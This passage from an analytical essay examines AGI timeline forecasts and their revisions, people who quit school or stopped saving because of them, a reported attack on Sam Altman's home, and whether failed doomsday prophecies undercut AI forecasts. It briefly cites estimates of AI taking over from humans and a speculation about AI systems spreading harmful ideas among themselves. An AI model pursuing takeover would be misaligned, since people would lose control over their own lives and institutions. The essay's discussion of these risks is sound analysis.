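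The most likely year and the median year can differ because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives AGI a 12 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2028, and spreads the remaining 50 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2028. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 32 percent, so the forecaster thinks it probably won't have arrived by then.

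### How 2027 came to look like a prediction

Few people who read a forecast's title will work through the probabilities behind it. At the end of December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, and news outlets treated this as a postponement. The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that a "doom timeline" had slipped by about three years, with superintelligence now due in 2034. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Both outlets pointed out that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity. *AI 2027* had given one only because a story has to set its events in some year.

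In a post on X that both outlets quoted, Kokotajlo wrote that the group had expected a later year than 2027 even at publication, and had since moved its dates slightly later still. His own estimate had moved from 2028 to around 2030. The press had measured the change from the year in the title, which made it look bigger. Newspapers had likewise credited William Miller with a day he never named. But Kokotajlo's group chose the title *AI 2027* knowing that the year was earlier than any of them expected on balance. The title probably helped attract attention. Antena 3, retelling a Guardian article, noted that the American vice-president, JD Vance, seemed to refer to the scenario in an interview.

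### Later, then sooner

The group moved its dates later in 2025 and has moved them earlier in every update of 2026. It also changed its milestones, so the dates don't form a single series. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone reached when a company would prefer AI researchers with no humans to the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

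| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before the November update | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

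The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters were. The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070, so his middle 80 percent covered 43 years. Kokotajlo's covered just over three years, from January 2027 to April 2030.

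Some of the changes followed new measurements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of how long this horizon takes to double because new models had kept to a fast trend. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5.

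Other changes were matters of judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80 percent reliability. He lowered this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

By August the group had added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Write *u* for the speed-up, so that *u* = 2 means twice as fast. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that *u* was then 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to *u* = 20. The quantity *u* − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, and

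5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the present value of *u*, which nobody knows well. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4. The same formula gives May 2029 if *u* starts at 1.2 and September 2027 if it starts at 4. Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that this method, the time horizon and AI companies' revenue all led to similar dates. But all three fed into the same model of how fast AI improves, so they could share its mistakes.

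The November change was the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by then. Everyone in the group now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

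They had also been comparing actual events with the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August the group estimated 70 to 90 percent. In November they judged the acceleration due to AI to be five months ahead of the scenario, though this comparison is narrower than the earlier ones.

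The forecasters acknowledged that they had published the November forecast hastily, because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, and they could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong. Their methods gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At 1.3, with the same 80 percent share, AI's own contribution would be little more than 1.2. One report about one company influenced the update most, so a better measurement could move the dates back again.

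Others read the same METR report differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people now expected superintelligence that year. He thought a plan was bad if it assumed superintelligence would come after 2027, or if it depended on superintelligence arriving that year. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months.

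The AI Futures forecasts are also conditional. The August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The forecasters want such a slowdown. If it happens and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast will be hard to score.

### Other forecasters and a company's goal

Larger groups of forecasters gave later dates, though they did so before METR's report. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone requires one system to pass a conversation test, do well on a reading test and a mathematics exam for college applicants, and learn an old video game. The stronger one also requires, among other things, passing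 a much harder conversation test and assembling a model car, so it depends partly on progress in robotics.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, was 2047. The experts' answers together imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent).

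Different definitions explain part of the spread between these dates, but the widest gap comes from a disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the Institute's definition of AGI, yet the AI Futures forecasters think such AI has a substantial chance of arriving more than twenty years before the experts' median.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of building an automated AI researcher, by which OpenAI means a system that can carry out larger research projects on its own. The company's target date is March 2028, which is a goal rather than a forecast. A company can set a target to focus its staff or impress investors without thinking it will probably succeed, so OpenAI's median forecast can't be inferred from the date. The target is still some evidence of what the company considers possible,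 and OpenAI is spending money to meet it.

### Acts that pay only if the forecast is right

A person who stops saving for old age gains if the world ends or money loses its value first, and loses otherwise. Suppose the extra spending now is worth *b* to her if the forecast is right, and being short of money later costs her *c* if it is wrong. With a credence of *p* in the forecast, she comes out ahead on average only if

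*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, so *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If poverty in old age would hurt four times as much as the extra spending pleases her, *p* has to be above 80 percent.

The best-known person to forgo retirement savings because of an AI forecast is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He said in an October 2026 interview that he did not save for retirement, and Mint reports that he questioned whether he would live long enough to need the money. He also thought it more than 50 percent likely that humanity had less than a decade left.

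Headlines combined the two statements, as in NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. But Soares left Google in 2014 and said he had not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace pension account, for about a decade. He therefore stopped long before *AI 2027* or any of the current forecasts. People can't keep contributing to a former employer's plan, so part of what he described happens to anyone who changes jobs. His choice is evidence that he has long feared extinction, but he did not connect it to a particular year. He also said extinction was not inevitable.

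Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was not paying into a 401(k) in 2023 either, but for a different reason. He told Marketplace, in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, that he thought the probability of catastrophe over a longer period was substantial and that he wanted his money to be "more liquid". He was thinking of a disaster that people would survive and need cash for, such as an armed conflict involving AI. Hendrycks may lose tax advantages, but if no disaster comes he will still have whatever he saved elsewhere.

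The same programme interviewed Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI. They had not opened a college savings account for their children, then aged eight and six, because they expected AI to become smarter than most people. They were taking an expensive extra holiday, partly with the money they were not saving for college. Sharon Korinek also saw no point in going back to office work and had not done so. They were acting on an expectation of economic change, not the end of the world. If they are wrong, their children may have less money for college.

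Bets are the simplest case because their only purpose is the payoff. One reader commenting on a forum copy of *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He recognised that the offer would not suit people who are sure that doom or utopia will soon follow AGI, since they would have no use for the winnings.

### Acts meant to change the outcome

Leaving university to work on AI safety can make sense for a student even if she thinks a catastrophe soon is unlikely. If she sees a one in ten chance of catastrophe within five years, she could probably still graduate as usual, but she may decide that helping to prevent it matters more than finishing on time. Her leaving is therefore weak evidence of when she expects AGI, just as Jehovah's Witnesses selling their homes to preach was weak evidence of how sure they were that the end would come in 1975.

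Students often have both kinds of reason. Joshua Clymer took a gap year from Columbia University in 2022 to work at the Center for AI Safety, and in 2023 he told Marketplace that he didn't expect to return. He wanted to help prevent a catastrophe. He also thought AI would very likely replace most jobs within two decades, so spending two years on a degree seemed a waste. A colleague at the centre had left Stanford because AI was developing so fast. Everyone Marketplace interviewed admitted they might be wrong.

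Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, came closer to acting on a deadline. She told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (quoted in Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She would have graduated in 2027 after the usual four years. She too went to work at the Center for AI Safety, as a technical writer, and had no plans to return to MIT.

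The same article quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had belonged to the university's AI safety club. He argued that if AI will automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year lost from a short career. He thought AGI was maybe four years away. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, disagreed, calling AGI within five years "extremely unlikely". Those five years have not passed, so it is too early to tell who is right.

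Researchers have also resigned. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google to speak more freely about the risks, according to NDTV. He puts the chance that AI takes over at 10 to 20 percent and calls this "just a wild guess". Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. None of these reasons depends on a date for transformative AI. Hinton's figure is high enough to make warning people worthwhile, though it would be far too low to justify spending a pension.

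### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a bottle of burning fuel at Altman's house in San Francisco and set part of a gate on fire. Within an hour, police say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters. The criminal complaint alleges that he hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside" (Fortune, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas.

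He faces eight state charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. These charges carry 19 years to life in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists federal charges of attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, and alleges that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

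Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* describes a three-part document that police say Moreno-Gama was carrying. One part, titled "Your Last Warning", called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Another discussed "our impending extinction", and the last was a letter to Altman. According to The Indian Express, authorities also quoted him as writing that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example" to show he was sincere.

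These reports show that he feared extinction, and "impending" means he expected it soon, but none of the published passages names a year or mentions *AI 2027*. The case therefore isn't evidence that dated forecasts cause violence, although frequent talk of short timelines could have added to his sense of urgency.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed the attack on "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). She told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. Prosecutors say he spent weeks planning, obtained a gun and ammunition, and drove to California with a list of targets. Both accounts could be partly true, since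 a person with psychosis can still plan. The judge who kept him in jail accepted that he might be seriously ill but considered him a danger to the public.

On 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that one of his diagnoses could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of an ordinary prosecution. Ward said that the defence was not pursuing this for now, and that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. No court had yet ruled on the charges.

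Some coverage made the official position sound firmer than it was. The Indian Express quoted the United States attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying that "we will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". ABC News (2026) gave the full sentence, which began with the condition that the evidence show that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

The Future of Life Institute and other organisations that warn about AI condemned the attack. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. Two days after the attack, a car stopped in front of Altman's house, and a passenger appeared to fire a shot at the house before the car drove off. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun. Thubron's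 report gives no motive for that incident, so it should not count as a second attack over AI.

If prosecutors are right about the motive, this act was also meant to change the outcome, and it shows a danger in the reasoning behind such acts. When someone believes everyone's life is at stake, even a small chance of helping can seem to justify almost any action. Blair and Clymer themselves bore most of the consequences of their decisions, but this act affected Altman's family and OpenAI's staff, who had no say in it.

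### Which costs are documented

The attack is the best-documented harm, with video, police records and court records. It burnt only a gate, but it could have killed the people in the house and at OpenAI's offices. Moreno-Gama may spend decades in prison. Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to dissuade "the next person". The further attacks he fears are possible, but nobody can yet say how likely they are.

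The evidence for the personal decisions is mostly what people told journalists. Those people have little reason to invent an unfinished degree or an unused pension account, and anyone could check some of what they gave up, such as a place at MIT. But the reports include no estimate of what Soares or the Korineks have lost, and we can't tell from these interviews how many others have made similar choices. Journalists look for striking cases, and several of the people they found worked in the same office.

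Most of these losses are also smaller so far, or easier to reverse, than those of the Dami Mission's followers, who sold their homes. A student can often return to university, and a worker who stopped saving at 30 can start again at 40, though with fewer years for the money to grow. It is reasonable to fear that many people will reach old age poor because they trusted an AI timeline, but that harm would come in the future. The Korineks' older child will turn eighteen in about 2033, and the family won't know until then what it cost them not to save for college.

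## Whether failed end dates count against forecasts about AI

People who have left university or stopped saving because of AI will wait years to learn whether they were right. Some critics think they can judge sooner, because everyone who has named a date for the end of the world has been wrong so far. These critics put AI forecasts in the same reference class as those failures, meaning the set of past cases used to set a starting probability for a new case.

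### The argument from past failures

Briggs (2022) made this argument in *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and many worry about AI. He imagined a stranger announcing that God is coming, perhaps in twenty years and perhaps in two hundred, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare properly and will all die if they don't. Briggs thought most arguments for investing heavily in AI safety research had the same form. People had made many claims of this kind, and all had been wrong so far, so he gave such claims almost no weight.

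Thelot (2026) describes the resemblance in more detail in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Stories about the end of the world typically start with a corrupt present and a prophecy, followed by a time of trials, a moment when humanity might not survive, a rescue, and finally a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, and the rescuer is the researcher who gets a superintelligence to share human values. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI deserve less attention from policymakers and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

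Secular predictions of catastrophe have a poor record too, which weakens the reply that the failed predictions were mostly religious whereas AI forecasters use data. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor lists a century of them. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In the 1950s people feared that radioactive fallout from "cobalt bombs" would kill all life. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of materials and poison the world. Landau-Taylor argues that in each case people began with a sound claim that something could in principle destroy civilisation, then concluded without good reason that it soon would.

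The argument is strongest for people who can't check the technical case for short AI timelines. They know that intelligent and sincere people find that case persuasive, but the same was true of William Miller's arithmetic. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the same forum by a philosophy and religious studies student, argues that anyone who predicts the end should show how the prediction differs from the failed ones and why the difference makes it more believable.

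That is a fair demand, but the resemblance between the stories is weaker evidence than Thelot suggests. Thelot's examples of the rescue include scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If an asteroid were approaching, people would tell its story in much the same order, so the order can't show whether a danger is real. One reader of Briggs's post suggested that AI may be a real danger that nobody knows how to describe, so people use the religious stories they already know. Briggs still thought the match was "at minimum an exceptional coincidence", but he called this explanation underrated and said he had been thinking about it.

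The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *When AI Prophecy Fails* (2018), also compares AI stories with the Millerites and Harold Camping. But she objects to judging a prophecy only by whether its date proves right. Prophets such as Jeremiah warned people about their behaviour and where it would lead, and she finds the same moral commentary in the *Terminator* films, where soldiers rush to hand their weapons to a machine. Such a warning can be useful even if the predicted disaster never happens, because people may have changed their behaviour. For example, Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed apocalypses, but also says most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s.

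### What Laplace's rule gives

The usual way to turn a run of failures into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the first trial. This has the same effect as starting the count with one success and one failure, so the rule never gives a probability of zero.

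According to Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026), a tally called the Doomsday Scoreboard lists 278 failed predictions of the end, with another 15 pending. With no successes in 278 trials, the rule gives

(0 + 1) ÷ (278 + 2) = 1/280,

or about 0.36 percent. The exact length of the list matters little. Thelot cites one with more than 200 entries, and 200 failures would give 1/202, which is about half a percent.

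Even if this figure is right, it is only a starting point. Suppose someone then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if the new prediction is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:279 to 100:279, a probability of about 26 percent. An AI forecaster can therefore accept 1/280 and still be worried. The disagreement is then about how strong the evidence for short timelines is, which can't be determined from the list of failures.

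There is also good reason not to accept 1/280. Laplace's rule assumes that every prediction has the same unknown chance of success, but the people on the list reached their dates in very different ways. The astrologers who predicted a flood in London in 1524 were wrong, but their failure is no reason to ignore a modern flood forecast. Suppose 250 of the people on the list relied on scripture or visions and 28 on physical or economic trends. (These numbers are invented, because the tally is not sorted by method.) The rule then gives the next prediction based on scripture or visions a 1/252 chance of success, and the next one based on trends a 1/30 chance. It gives a prediction made by an untried method a chance of one half, but only because there is no data on that method.

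Many of the failed dates are also not independent of each other. Camping predicted several of them, and believers in the sabbatical millennium derived AD 500, AD 801 and 1975 from the same reading of Genesis. If fifty failures come from one mistaken method, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

Finally, 1/280 is the chance that an unqualified prediction of the world's end is right. Most AI timelines are about when a technology will arrive, not whether it will then kill everyone. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by some year and, if it arrives, a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. The chance of both is 5 percent. Failed prophecies might be a reason to doubt the 10 percent, but they are hardly evidence about when AGI will arrive.

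### Other reference classes

When Briggs published his argument, a reader replied with examples of warnings that had come true, or could have. A physicist in 1942 might have said that atomic weapons were coming, in ten years or a hundred. A doctor in January 2020 might have said that a new disease could kill millions. An Aztec scout in 1519 might have reported strangers arriving in giant boats. These examples show that a class containing only failed warnings leaves out some relevant history, but they can't show how often such warnings are right, because the reader picked them knowing how they turned out. Briggs answered that he meant a narrower class of predictions, which say that a godlike being is coming and that people's preparations will decide between paradise and ruin.

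In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) examined how much the choice of class matters. He collected dozens of possible classes and calculated how often the cases in each had ended badly. The starting probability that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. The table shows four of his classes.

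| Reference class | What he estimated | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | Share of other species that die out when one appears | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |

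The first average is more than a thousand times the second. A person who thinks of AGI as a new species, as many AI safety researchers do, will start out far more worried than one who thinks of it as another alleged threat.

The figures for inventions also show how much an estimate can depend on the formula when an event has never happened. Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half a success and half a failure. With no successes, it gives 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). His lowest figure, 0.6 percent, corresponds to about 81 threatening inventions that did not kill everyone, and his highest to about seven. The figures differ because he could count each invention or only each broad category. His variant gives 1/558 for the 278 failed end dates, about half of what Laplace's rule gives.

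Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and warns readers not to treat his numbers as final. Critics call the method "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's reference class with one of its own. He replies that the exercise is still informative, because it shows which comparison someone needs to reach a high or low number. His results support this modest claim, since most of his classes implied less than an even chance of extinction, but several implied a chance far above 1/280.

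*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects estimating the risk of AI-caused extinction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but AI-caused extinction has no comparable set of past cases. This is an argument against governments relying on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone. It applies equally to an estimate of 1/280, so a critic can't use it to dismiss high estimates and then cite the failed prophets to defend a low one.

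Earlier forecasts about AI are probably the most relevant class for timelines. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* quotes James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI research, which found that most people in the field were disappointed with the previous 25 years. In 1981 Japan launched the Fifth Generation Project, an ambitious AI programme that spent $850 million and ended quietly in 1992. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, cites the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that greater-than-human intelligence would most likely come within thirty years, and no later than 2030. It also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that by 2019 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers.

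Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, and Kurzweil was plainly wrong about 2019. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that AGI will arrive by a particular year. But forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Daniel Kokotajlo's group concluded in November 2026 that it had underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI development. A reference class of only overconfident promises would leave out errors like that one.

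### Would anyone be left to record a true prediction?

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs, argues that a list of past predictions of human extinction could contain only failures, because if one had come true, nobody would be here to add it. People can look back only on a history in which humanity survived, however dangerous that history was. The philosophers and scientists Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this effect "anthropic shadow" and think it leads people to underestimate risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Memetic Judo #1* makes a similar point about predictions that can come true only once.

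Another commenter on the reply, Toby, doubted that survival distorts the estimate at all. Suppose someone starts with a blue tile and tosses a biased coin hundreds of times. Whenever the coin lands heads, the tile may be painted red. People who finish with a blue tile will, on average, have seen fewer heads than expected from the coin's bias. Yet each of them should still estimate the bias from the tosses they saw, without correcting for the blue tile, because a blue tile is also more likely if the coin rarely lands heads. By the same reasoning, people who find themselves alive should not raise their estimate of how often catastrophes happen.

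The post's author replied that the two cases differ because a person with a red tile can still see it, while the dead can't observe anything. Toby accepted the difference but didn't see why it should change the calculation. Neither settled the question, and philosophers still disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence.

Whatever the answer, most of the failed predictions are ordinary evidence against the methods that produced them, because many people would have survived to see them come true. The Raptures predicted by the Dami Mission and Camping would have left people behind to notice them, and the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive.

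Survivorship therefore matters mainly for predictions that everyone will die at once. A forecast of human extinction from AI may be one, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding and then research years before anyone dies, and people would notice if those stages didn't happen. Forecasters can't excuse a missed AGI date by saying that nobody could have seen a correct one.

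### Why nobody believes Nongqawuse now

The list of failed predictions may also be misleading because beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear. Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026) explains this using the cattle-killing. Kulveit co-wrote a paper on "gradual disempowerment", the possibility that people slowly lose control of the economy, the state and their own culture to AI.

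Kulveit treats ideas as things that are copied from person to person with small changes, and some versions spread better than others. His example is recipes for Black Forest cake. A version that tastes good or photographs well will spread, but one that killed the cook would not be passed on for long. He compares this to disease. Ebola spreads badly because it kills most of its hosts quickly, while Covid spread well partly because most people survived it. In his account, the Xhosa prophecy was like a virus that was too deadly, and the belief died out because it destroyed the community that held it. Harmful ideologies that last usually direct the harm at other people.

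He then argues that AI could remove this limit. A virus that lives mainly in one species can be extremely deadly to another, because it doesn't need the second species in order to spread. If AI systems pass ideas mostly to one another, those ideas can survive even if they are disastrous for humans. In his early, harmless example, Google's AI told people in May 2024 to put glue on pizza, repeating an old joke from Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote an article, which AI systems were soon citing to recommend glue. Kulveit thinks ideas are more likely to lead people to spend their resources on spreading them through AI, and he doesn't expect a repeat of the cattle-killing. He writes that voting would be no protection, since the Xhosa "would have voted to kill the cattle".

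The history doesn't fit Kulveit's account very well. About 40,000 people starved and the survivors lost most of their land, but the Xhosa did not die out. One reader pointed out that they now number more than nine million. Their survival suggests that the prophecy disappeared mainly because its dates failed. Camping's prophecy disappeared for the same reason, without killing his listeners. The Xhosa idea had also survived the failure of Nxele's similar prophecy around 1818. The selection Kulveit describes can be slow. Another reader noted that people in China kept taking poisonous "immortality" elixirs for centuries.

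Readers also questioned Kulveit's inference from the Xhosa to AI. Ideas that no longer depend on human survival might neither help nor harm it, so Kulveit needs a further reason to expect harm. One reader quoted the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that people will still choose which culture to consume and that they have strong instincts against dying. Someone replied that culture also shapes what people want, so wealth and free choice may protect them less than Davidson thinks. Kulveit identifies a possible danger, but neither he nor his readers had evidence of how large it is.

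His basic point about selection still helps in judging the reference class. Most apocalyptic churches that exist today have teachings that let members keep working and raising children. Seventh-day Adventists, for example, no longer name a day. Someone who knew only the surviving groups would underestimate how much harm a date can do.

Selection also gives little protection against mistakes about AI. A person who stops saving at 30 because of a wrong forecast of AI catastrophe may not suffer for it until 65, and by then the belief could have spread to many others. The opposite mistake is even harder for selection to correct. If people wrongly believe that advanced AI is safe, and it kills everyone, there will be no community of more cautious people left to replace them.

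### Are AI forecasts different?

Defenders of AI forecasts usually begin by pointing out that METR can test what AI systems can do, whereas nobody could measure how close Christ was to returning. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* accepts that measurement can make predictions of disaster credible, but gives climate science as its example. It cites a review of 17 climate models published since 1970. All of them correctly projected warming, and ten were consistent with the amount that followed. According to the paper, AI researchers have no such record.

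A reader who had worked on climate for almost ten years objected that this compares different things. Climate scientists have been right about intermediate steps, such as rising temperatures, but AI forecasters have also made many correct predictions about the speed of progress. In both fields, the predicted catastrophe had not happened yet. The author replied that hurricanes, fires and melting glaciers already look apocalyptic. That answers only part of the objection, because AI forecasters can be right about intermediate steps too. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's group found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario was too fast, but readers could check it well before its end date, whereas the Millerites had no similar test before 22 October 1844.

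Landau-Taylor thinks the measurements mostly make guesses look rigorous. He points to a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra compared computers with brains to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. She said she had assumed a "relatively unrealistic" path because it was easier to analyse. His criticism has some force, because METR measures how long a task AI can complete, but forecasters still have to decide how long a task it must manage before it can replace a programmer. When Kokotajlo lowered his threshold, his date moved earlier without any change in the trend.

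The second claimed difference is that AI forecasters give probabilities, whereas Camping claimed to be certain. Landau-Taylor replies that careful experts describe only possible scenarios, and so "are never publicly proven wrong", while journalists and activists drop the qualifications. The coverage of *AI 2027* supports his point about dropped qualifications. As for the experts, nobody can refute a single forecast of 25 percent, but people can score a long series of them. If events that a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance happen only one time in twenty, the forecaster is overconfident.

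Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity are much harder to score. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at roughly 95 to 100 percent, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and the investor Marc Andreessen at zero. It contrasts these estimates with a calculation from three and a half centuries ago that anyone could check by repeating it from the same sources. People who disagree about AI extinction have no such calculation to check, so Andreessen's zero is as hard to defend as Yudkowsky's 95 percent or more.

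The third difference is that AI companies can help to bring about what they predict. Camping could not cause an earthquake, and killing cattle could not raise the dead, but a company that spends billions of dollars on AI research may well produce better AI. Forecasts can also contribute to this. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found the companies now developing it. This is the hardest of the three differences for critics to dismiss, but it shows only that people are trying to build AGI. They may still fail, as the Fifth Generation Project did despite having money and talented engineers.

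Critics also question the forecasters' motives and their independence from one another. A company that is raising money benefits if investors think AGI is close, so its predictions deserve somewhat less trust. That motive doesn't explain the forecasts of Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely, or of academics who own no shares in AI companies. Shared beliefs are a more general problem. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* argues that the effective altruism movement shares the optimism about AI's abilities that is driving investment. If forecasters read the same posts and use the same METR data, ten who agree may provide little more evidence than one. The Millerite leaders made the mistake of treating agreement as independent evidence when they took their followers' conviction as a sign that the October date was right.

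The other common complaint is that forecasters move their dates. Camping and Nongqawuse did so only after a date had failed, and always chose a later one. Kokotajlo's group changed its dates before any of them had passed, to later ones in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, in response to new measurements and changes of judgement. People should change their forecasts when they learn something, so moving a date is not a bad sign in itself, but it becomes a problem if nobody ever holds forecasters to the dates they gave before.

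### What a missed date should change

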